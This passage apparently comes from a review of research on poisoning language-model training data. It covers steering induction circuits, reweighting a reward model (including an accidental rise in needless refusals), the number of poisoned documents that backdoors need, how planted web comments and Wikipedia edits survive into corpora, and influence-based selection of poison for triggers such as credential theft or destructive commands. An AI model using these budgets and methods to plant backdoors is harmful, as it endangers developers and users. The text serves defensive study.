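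Chen, Luo and Pan scored every sample from the part of early training when induction heads form, about 800 to 1,200 steps depending on the model. They then retrained the models with the original data order and random seeds, but either ignored the highest-scoring samples or added copies of them. Ignoring these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Ignoring or repeating random samples had almost no effect. The results were similar when they targeted the heads that attend to the previous token.

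Many of the top samples were extremely repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, database rows and gibberish. As before, a search for repetition might have worked just as well, but this time the researchers tested that possibility. They built a comparison set that matched the chosen samples in repeated word sequences, subject areas and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable text is. The comparison set sped up the circuit less than the chosen samples did, so the influence scores contained information that these simpler measures missed.

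Chen, Luo and Pan say the intervention affects at most 10% of samples. This is a share of the formation window, not of the whole corpus. But for the 160-million-parameter model, they added 100,000 copies to a window of 819,200 samples, which is about 12%.

Yet the models all ended up with similar induction scores, whether the researchers had removed samples, repeated them or done neither. The heads developed even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window. This is partly because the top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total influence. Deleting them leaves at least half, so the circuit still forms, but more slowly.

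Wang and Murfet got much stronger suppression because they removed the incentive to copy from almost all of the training text. The two studies suggest that an attacker can't stop a useful circuit from forming by changing a small share of the data when much of the data supports that circuit. A circuit that depends on rare data might be much more fragile, but neither group tested one.

Chen, Luo and Pan also found that circuits were harder to isolate in the largest model. In the 14-million-parameter model, their interventions changed each head's induction score by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, possibly compensating for the loss. Weakening a targeted head could therefore leave the capability intact.

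### Synthetic text that worked on larger models

In a further experiment, Chen, Luo and Pan took the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the smallest model, had another language model describe the patterns in them, and used programs to generate new text with the same patterns. They added this text to the training data of all four models and measured the induction score at the end of the formation window.

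| Parameters | Synthetic samples added | As a share of the window | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 9.8% | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 1.6% | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 2.0% | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The scores rose by between 10% and 16%. Patterns from the smallest model also worked on a model 11 times its size, and worked better than patterns from the larger model's own top samples, which raised its score by only 2.6%. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the same structures in text drive this circuit at every size they tried. They give no error bars for these scores, so the difference between the two sources of patterns may not be meaningful. The transfer is still important because an outsider who can't inspect the victim model can study a small public one instead.

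This experiment is the closest to what an outsider could do, since it only added text and used a different model to choose it. But the researchers also controlled when in training each model saw the text, which someone who plants documents on the web normally can't do. And the scores were higher because a circuit formed earlier, though it would have formed without the added text.

In the smallest model, synthetic samples beat natural ones up to 50,000 samples, but natural samples did better at 100,000. The researchers think their templates had run out of variety by then. Three models trained with extra data did about as well as untreated ones on tests of general language modelling and factual recall. So, unlike the multipliers in Wang and Murfet's experiment, these additions changed how a circuit developed without measurably harming the model's other abilities.

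The method also takes fairly little compute. Ranking the training samples took 11.6 hours on an A100 graphics processor for the smallest Pythia model and 384 hours for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For OLMo-2-7B, however, Chen, Luo and Pan only looked at which samples ranked highest and did not retrain the model, so nobody knows whether those samples would have changed its circuits. They mention targeted poisoning as a theoretical misuse of their method but did not test it.

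### Steering without a map of the circuit

Researchers understood the induction circuit in detail before anyone tried to steer it, but they have no such account of most behaviours an attacker would care about, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to study refusal without one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often label, and selected 75 features of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They fitted a linear formula that predicts from these features how likely the model is to refuse, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the formula.

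Some examples mainly affected features they weren't meant to affect. Retraining without them gave an accuracy up to 4.5 percentage points higher than training on the full set. But the formula approximates the real mechanism poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse in 69.6% of cases, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The improvement over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where the formula was right in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50%. An attacker who used data to change the formula's predictions therefore couldn't be confident that the model's behavior would change in the same way.

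*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes another experiment done without a known circuit. The researchers trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids of 16 by 16 sites, each containing a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn this rule more easily from sparser grids. When the researchers retrained it on data weighted towards sparse grids, it learned to generate connected paths sooner, and with denser grids it learned more slowly. The prediction was successful, but it concerned only how quickly a behaviour appeared. The researchers judged the model by how far up the grid its paths reached, and did not identify what had changed inside it.

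### Debiasing a reward model

In the largest experiment of this kind, Wang and colleagues retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, and a chatbot trained against one learns to exploit this. RM-Bench, a benchmark, measures the problem by pairing correct and incorrect answers in various styles. The correct answer is longer or more formatted on the Easy split, both answers have the same style on the Normal split, and the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted on the Hard split.

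Wang and colleagues used the losses on these three splits as their observables and calculated a reweighting that should lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy. They also tried a finer version with 15 observables, which separated the splits by subject. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
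|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The model relied less on style, as intended, but did not become a better judge overall. Accuracy on Hard questions rose by 36 points for general chat but only 0.3 for code.

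The reweighting had one severe side effect, on RM-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct choice for these prompts is a helpful answer over a refusal. On their Easy version, accuracy fell by 44.1 points to 52.2%, so the model preferred the needless refusal almost half the time. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The reweighting had sharply reduced the influence of these pairs, partly because of their length. When the researchers reset these pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard was still 14.6 points.

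Those pairs make up 2.8% of the data. In a model that had already been pushed away from long answers, their weights accounted for about 31 points of accuracy on a safety-relevant question. Nobody intended this effect, and the three observables did not reveal it because they averaged over all subjects. The version with 15 observables almost avoided the problem, with a drop of 1.7 points, but it gained less on Hard and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

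Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, setting the weights by answer length alone, and it did much worse. It raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points but lowered it by 41 on Easy and by 9.4 on RewardBench 2. They ran it only once and concede that a better-tuned version might find a reasonable balance.

The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also raised accuracy on Hard in two other Gemma 2 models without any new measurements, by 16.0 points in the one with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in the one with 27 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. An attacker's stand-in model would therefore need to resemble the victim model quite closely, at least for this kind of target.

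The experiment is weaker evidence about mechanisms than its size suggests, because it steered a behaviour more directly than a circuit. Its observables were losses on benchmark questions, and the researchers judged the result by accuracy on the same questions. RewardBench 2 was not a fully independent check either, because they consulted it when choosing their target. Losses averaged over nearby settings may reflect how the model computes its scores, but the researchers did not look for a component that detects length or show that one had changed.

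### Model size, share of the data and access

The direct evidence about circuits therefore comes only from models with up to 160 million parameters, and the evidence from larger models is about behaviour. The experiments also changed far more data than an outsider could expect to change.

| Experiment | What it did | Largest model retrained | Data changed | Control it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
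| Token weights | Sped up, strengthened or suppressed the induction circuit | 3 million parameters | The weight of every token with a negative score | The training code |
| Bracket runs | Installed a new pattern of responses | 3 million parameters | About half of all closing curly brackets | The whole corpus |
| Bracket rules | Selected one of two known rules | A toy transformer | 18% or 34% of the original strings removed | Adding and removing examples |
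| Natural samples | Sped up or delayed induction heads | 160 million parameters | Up to 12% of samples in a window | The data and its order |
| Synthetic samples | Sped up induction heads | 160 million parameters | 1.2% to 9.8% of samples in a window | Adding text at a chosen time |
| Reward model | Shifted a behaviour | 27 billion parameters | Weights across 74,508 pairs, with 5.3% of labels swapped | The whole dataset |

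The smallest share in the table, 1.2%, gave a head start of 0.05 on the induction score. The same share of a trillion-token corpus would be 12 billion tokens. A shorter window would require less text, but an outsider would have to get that text into the right part of the training run. The developers in these experiments could reweight, remove and schedule any of the training data.

Attackers can more easily get access to the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining. The reward model's training set had fewer than 80,000 pairs and combined seven public sources. Of the 2,112 pairs behind the safety problem, 1,956 came from one source, so whoever supplied that source could have changed nearly all of them.

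## How much poisoned data known attacks need

In the experiments on circuits, researchers altered between about 1% and half of the data they used. Attacks on a model's outputs have succeeded with a much smaller share, and researchers have measured how small that share can be in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A defender can use these results to estimate how much poisoned data an output attack needs, but has to measure that data in the right unit and allow for planted text that never reaches training.

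### A near-constant number of documents

Until 2025, researchers mostly described the amount of poisoned data in a pretraining attack as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data at every model size. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues equated that with about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a price of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images.

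Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training data made large models look safer than small ones, because developers train larger models on more text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, which is more than most outsiders could place.

Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions, and trained every combination three times.

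The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can hold a conversation. They measured it by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was visibly degraded.

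At every model size, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

The true threshold may be well below 250, since nobody trained a model with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Charts from Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, show the backdoor emerging in the 7-billion and 13-billion models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million model needed about 150 to 250. "Near-constant" is a fair description, but the small difference favours attackers of larger models.

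Souly and colleagues then resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to teach it a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. It made little difference whether they introduced the poison a quarter of the way through the original training run, halfway through or near the end.

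### Fine-tuning and later clean training

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and attacks on it need fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

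The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and when the researchers lowered GPT-3.5's by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. Poison concentrated at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed undid its effect. Poison at the end worked when the learning rate stayed constant, but failed when the rate had fallen almost to zero by then. Attackers who can't see the training settings therefore can't know exactly how many poisoned examples they need, and a published number may not apply to a defender's model if it was trained with different settings.

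Clean training after the attack weakened the backdoors at very different speeds. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread the poison. In Llama, about 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples brought it close to zero. Training against the planted behaviour worked faster, though it used examples chosen by people who knew what the backdoor did. After about 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 worked less than 30% of the time, and similar training nearly eliminated the one in Pythia.

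Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, and they did not establish whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data than simple ones. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters, and that earlier researchers found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safeguards than to make a model produce gibberish.

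### Four ways to measure the same attack

Fendley and colleagues define an attack's efficiency as the relationship between how much data the attacker poisons and how well the attack works. Because the amount of poisoned data can be measured in several ways, the table below gives the 250-document result in four units, for the smallest and largest models at the standard corpus size. Souly and colleagues report the number of documents and the share of tokens. The other two rows are calculated from assumed round numbers, an average of 1,000 tokens per ordinary document and a batch of a million tokens per training step.

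| Unit | 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 250 | 250 |
| Share of documents | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| Share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Exposure per training step | One poisoned document every 48 steps | One poisoned document every 1,040 steps |

The attacker has to do the same amount of work for both models because the number of poisoned documents is the same, but a reviewer is less likely to find the poison in the larger corpus, where it makes up a smaller share of the documents. Someone who reads 10,000 random documents has about a 19% chance of encountering a poisoned one in the smaller corpus and about a 1% chance in the larger one.

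The share of tokens also accounts for document length, which a count of documents leaves out. An attacker could exploit that omission because, as Anthropic points out, someone who can get one page into the corpus can make that page longer. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens.

Exposure per step is the measure closest to how training works, because models train batch by batch. Poisoned documents appear over 20 times as often in the smaller model's training, but in both models a single poisoned document makes up about 0.17% of a batch on about 250 separate steps. The long gaps between these steps evidently didn't undo the poison's effect.

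The Pythia experiments suggest that the number of training steps that include poisoned data matters too. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the attack needed more samples in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. In the most extreme case, the attack reached a high success rate after four batches of only poisoned data, or 4,096 samples. A single very long page may therefore help an attacker less than its length suggests if most of it lands in a few batches.

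For general sabotage, the share of the data is the right unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted constants. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth, well-behaved training problem would generally give an exponent a of exactly 2. Their fitted exponents weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, so the damage from a given poisoned share is hard to predict. But adding clean text reduces this kind of damage by lowering ε.

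A likely reason for the difference is that training on clean text counteracts sabotage but not a backdoor. Random corruption worsens predictions that every clean document helps correct. A backdoor's rare trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so adding more clean text does little to change what the model predicts after it.

### Harder behaviours have needed more poison

Two 2026 studies planted backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or calling other software. They give some idea of how the amount of poisoned data needed changes when the attacker wants the model to take an action instead of outputting gibberish.

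*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to do what the user asked and, when a trigger was present, also to send the user's credentials to an attacker. The attacker is the model's publisher, who controls all of the training. Across 161 runs, the paper varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. It counted the backdoor as installed if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time.

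No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, and runs commonly did so from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data didn't predict the outcome. Even when 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the dataset, the threshold was no lower. This agrees with Souly and colleagues, but it is a much weaker test because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in their work.

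Near the threshold, four runs with the same data and different random seeds ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A poisoning budget is therefore better understood as giving a probability of success than as a sharp limit, and a developer can't tell from the loss curve whether the attack worked.

The proportion of clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker poisoning a small dataset can therefore use too many poisoned examples as well as too few.

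The threshold of 750 to 1,000 is about ten times what GPT-3.5 needed to learn to switch languages. This may be because the behaviour is harder, but Pallakonda and colleagues also used a different model and different training settings. Changing the learning rate alone had changed the amount GPT-3.5 needed more than fourfold.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a more difficult attack. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through the usual later stages with clean data, which were instruction tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They aimed to make the finished agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

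With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place in front of the agent, the rate was 10.5%. On a single attempt, the two rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The style of the poisoned documents also made a large difference, as the ordinary trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts with a different style at the same 0.1%.

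That 0.1% amounted to 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, or 0.0005% of the tokens. The model then produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the 0.1% run with the same seed. The 2,500 documents were about 200 tokens each, or about 500,000 tokens in total, which is slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model reliably.

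So we shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. But Hu and colleagues don't show that theirs needs a fixed percentage of poisoned data either, because they never varied the amount of clean text. They ran the 2,500-document test only once, and an intermediate run with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned did worse, at 0.8%, than the 0.0005% run. At these levels, the measurements are too noisy to show how success depends on the amount of poison.

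The effect of model size is more worrying. At the same 0.1% poisoning rate, success with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. If that trend continues, attackers would need a smaller share of poisoned data to reach a given success rate in larger models, but the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model.

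### Whether planted text reaches training

All these figures count documents that were in the training data. An outsider has to publish text and hope that a crawler collects it, software extracts it from the page, and the developer's filters keep it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses along the way for comments posted under web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

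P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and detected comment sections on 3.4%. They didn't post anything on real sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in the archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general quality rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed a final quality classifier. About 5.5% survived all three, which gives

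0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Even a tiny share of a corpus can be a lot of documents. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try to poison between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus, which automated posting could manage.

That range assumes the attacker tries pages at random. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would lose text only in extraction and filtering. About 4% of the text survives those steps, so the attacker would need about 6,300 successful posts. But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment software accepted comments from people without an account, and the estimate leaves out moderators and spam protection. It is also based on one developer's filters. Actual losses could be much higher or lower.

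A bigger problem with combining this estimate with the 250-document result is that the planted comments were short. They averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, only 3% of the poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that 250 comments can plant a backdoor.

The type of poison also affects its survival. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company is better than another in 65.3%. The attack with the lowest measured budget is thus one of the easiest to destroy by accident. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because crawlers that read a page's text don't capture what the advertiser wrote. Repeatedly rewording comments to get past the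 filters didn't significantly improve their survival.

Graf and colleagues tested what surviving comments could do by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that favoured one company over a competitor. The attack used no trigger. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

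| 1.3-billion-parameter model | No poison | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Even the lowest share, about 520,000 tokens, changed the pretrained model noticeably, and the effect levelled off at 0.01%. But instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that their backdoor survived better in larger models. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. One possibility is that instruction tuning affects a general preference directly, but rarely affects a behaviour that appears only with its trigger.

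### Edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a much easier route into training data than comment sections, because nearly every large corpus includes it and developers often repeat it several times. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) gives some evidence about this route from 125 edits made in a real volunteer campaign, which was not an attack. The volunteers added sourced information about animal welfare to 115 articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians, and the edits survived Wikipedia's normal review.

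The researchers first took 36 of the added sections and paired each with another section of the same article. They used the training gradients of Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 by their relevance to various questions. On questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' sections filled 68% of the top five places. On other questions about the same organisations and people, they filled 52%, about the share expected by chance.

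In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage had influenced the model. In each of five runs with different random orderings, the ten passages with the most influence on animal-welfare questions all came from the volunteers. They also fine-tuned one model on only the volunteers' passages and another on only the unrelated ones. The first had 32% lower perplexity on the animal-welfare text.

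The experiments by Brazilek and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the edits have already shaped how leading models handle animal welfare. The experiments show that text about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare, which would probably be true whoever wrote it. The researchers made no comparison with similar text by other people, and they didn't examine what a chatbot would say. All three disclose that they work with or alongside animal-advocacy groups.

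The researchers also argue that a bigger corpus would dilute the effect by only a factor of two to five. But the edits made up half of the fine-tuning passages in the second experiment, and they would make up only about 0.000007% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. That figure assumes that each of the 118 passages is 1,000 tokens long and that a model sees each one nine times, the repetition the researchers assume for a leading model. The campaign does show that a few volunteers could place well over a hundred lasting passages in a source that developers trust.

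### Setting a budget

A defender can estimate how many documents an attacker must plant by taking the number that the most similar tested behaviour needed and dividing it by the chance that a planted document survives. If an attacker wants a simple association and 4% of planted text survives, the 250-document result implies about 6,300 placements, assuming each is as long as the documents in that experiment. Someone who supplies a fine-tuning dataset loses no examples to crawlers and might need only 50 to 90. How the poison enters the data can therefore affect the amount needed more than model size does. All of these figures are for poison that the attacker didn't optimise for a particular model, and careful selection might lower them.

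The figures below measure how much poisoned data it took to change a model's output, so they don't tell us how much it would take to change a chosen circuit. Redirecting a widely useful circuit, such as the induction circuit, might take a certain proportion of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents, because clean text keeps training that circuit. No published experiment has tested this.

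| Study | Model size | Target | Documents or examples | Share of training data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens | Adding documents |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo (size undisclosed) | Switching language after a trigger | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% of examples | Adding fine-tuning examples |
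| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion | Hidden theft of credentials | About 1,000 | 24% to 50% of examples, if the backdoor is to stay hidden | All of the fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues, higher share | 4 billion | Running a command, on 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts depending on the trigger | 500,000 | 0.1% of tokens | Adding pretraining documents |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest share | 4 billion | Running a command, on 1.4% of prompts | 2,500 | 0.0005% of tokens | Adding pretraining documents |
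| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Favouring a company, mostly lost after instruction tuning | About 10,000 short passages | 0.001% of tokens | Web comments (simulated) |
| Brazilek and colleagues (not an attack) | 1 billion | Better prediction of animal-welfare text | 118 passages | 50% to 100% of fine-tuning passages | Public editing of Wikipedia |

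## Whether influence estimates make poisoning cheaper

An attacker who could estimate in advance how each document would affect the model might need fewer documents than those budgets suggest, or less conspicuous ones. Influence functions and susceptibilities both provide such estimates, and the case for worrying about mechanism-targeted poisoning depends on these estimates being useful to an attacker. Experiments so far show that the choice of poison matters a great deal, but that influence estimates are an unreliable way to choose it.

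### Editing images that are already in the dataset

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to turn influence functions into an attack. The attacker can study a model similar to the victim and edit a small number of existing training documents, but doesn't add examples of the target behaviour or control the order of training.

The calculation starts from the influence I(z) of a training example z, which estimates how fast some measurement f of the model changes as z gets more weight. Replacing z with an edited version z′ amounts to removing one example and adding another, so the estimated change is

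Δf ≈ (1/n) [ I(z′) − I(z) ]

where n is the number of training examples. The attacker looks for small edits that make this difference large. Patterning leaves every document as it is and changes how much each one counts. Infusion counts every document equally and changes what some of them contain.

The idea dates from 2017, when Koh and Liang tried it on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. According to Rosser and colleagues, editing two training images flipped 77% of the test predictions. But Koh and Liang retrained only the last part of the network, which makes influence much easier to calculate accurately.

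Rosser and colleagues trained whole networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each run they picked one test image and one target class, edited 100 of the 45,000 training images, and repeated the last of ten passes through the data. Over 2,000 runs, the share in which the model predicted the target class rose from 10% to 37%. The initial 10% were runs in which the model already predicted the target class before the edits. Excluding those runs, the edits changed the prediction to the target class in 547 of 1,800 cases, or 30%.

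The influence estimates clearly contained useful information. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and editing randomly chosen images worked much less well than editing those selected using the estimates. But each set of 100 edits targeted only one picture. Inserting 100 copies of that picture with the wrong label generally worked better, although inserting one copy worked worse. The influence-based attack was therefore better concealed, because no training image carried a false label, but it didn't require fewer images.

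The effect also weakened when the researchers retrained for longer, including from scratch, which is a problem for anyone who has to edit the data before training begins. Edits calculated on one type of image network sometimes worked on another, but the transfer was weak and worked better in one direction than the other. Even these results may overstate the method's effectiveness, because the researchers tried three test images for each pair of classes and charted the best result.

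### Weaker results in language models

Rosser and colleagues next trained a small transformer to encrypt text by shifting each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. They altered 100 of its 30,000 training examples to make the model use the wrong shift. The wrong shift became more probable, but where the model had given the right answer a high probability, that probability stayed high.

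The successes followed patterns the model had already learned. With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better on shifts that share a factor with 26. It worked less well overall with a 29-letter alphabet, where no shift shares a factor with 29 because 29 is prime. The researchers conclude that the method mainly amplifies existing tendencies. In this experiment they also altered the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which an attacker cannot do by publishing text.

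They did edit real text in a third experiment, with an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to predict one animal where it would normally predict another. Changing about a tenth of the tokens in 100 stories raised the target animal's probability somewhat, and more than that of other animals. But the target became more likely than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested.

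The conditions favoured the attacker. All the edited stories appeared in the last 1,000 training steps, and the method did not require them to remain readable, so edits that are invisible in a photograph might be obvious in text. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or the training that follows it.

### Choosing which examples to poison

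Muhamed and colleagues varied only which examples carried the poison, and success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. They kept the model, trigger, target behaviour, clean data and number of poisoned examples the same.

Their main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to respond to a trigger by refusing an ordinary request, outputting a destructive command, or agreeing to a harmful request. Each training set contained two to five poisoned examples and 100 or 200 clean ones. The researchers compared more than a dozen influence methods with random selection and with their own method. Most of the influence methods score each candidate separately and add up the scores, while the researchers' method trains a small language model to predict from the text how well a whole set will work. Each trial run in the table tested one set.

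| How the set was chosen | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average set) | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best influence method for each task | 10 | 42% | 58% | 41% | 47% |
| One strong influence method | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of many random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned scorer of whole sets | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

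Muhamed and colleagues' main result is that the learned scorer beats the strongest influence methods by 30 points on average, but the scorer had 1,500 trial runs and the influence methods had 10. With 1,500 runs each, the gap is still large, at 21 points. The comparison with random search is more damaging for the influence methods, because random search did as well as they did on average when both had 1,500 runs.

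Influence scores look better when the attacker can run only a few trials. Ten trials were enough to find a refusal set that worked 42% of the time, compared with 4% for an average random set. On a much smaller model, with 360 million parameters, the influence method TRAK reached 36% after 10 trials and 54% after 1,500, while random search levelled off at about 45%.

Choosing poison by influence score can also work less well than choosing it at random. On the compliance task, the sets chosen by TRAK and several other influence methods never worked, while random sets worked 28% of the time on average. The Bayesian influence function, which is essentially a susceptibility with the loss on the target behaviour as the observable, also scored zero on this task. It reached 46% on the command task but didn't make the top ten for refusal. Nobody has tested patterning itself as a way to choose poison,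 and the results for the Bayesian influence function are the closest available evidence.

### Redundant and complementary examples

Part of the problem is that the individual scores are wrong. Muhamed and colleagues measured each candidate's actual effect on its own and compared the resulting ranking with TRAK's. The correlations, where 1 would mean identical rankings, were 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance, so for compliance TRAK tended to rank the weaker examples higher.

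Better individual scores wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the effects don't add up. The success R of a set S can be written as

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

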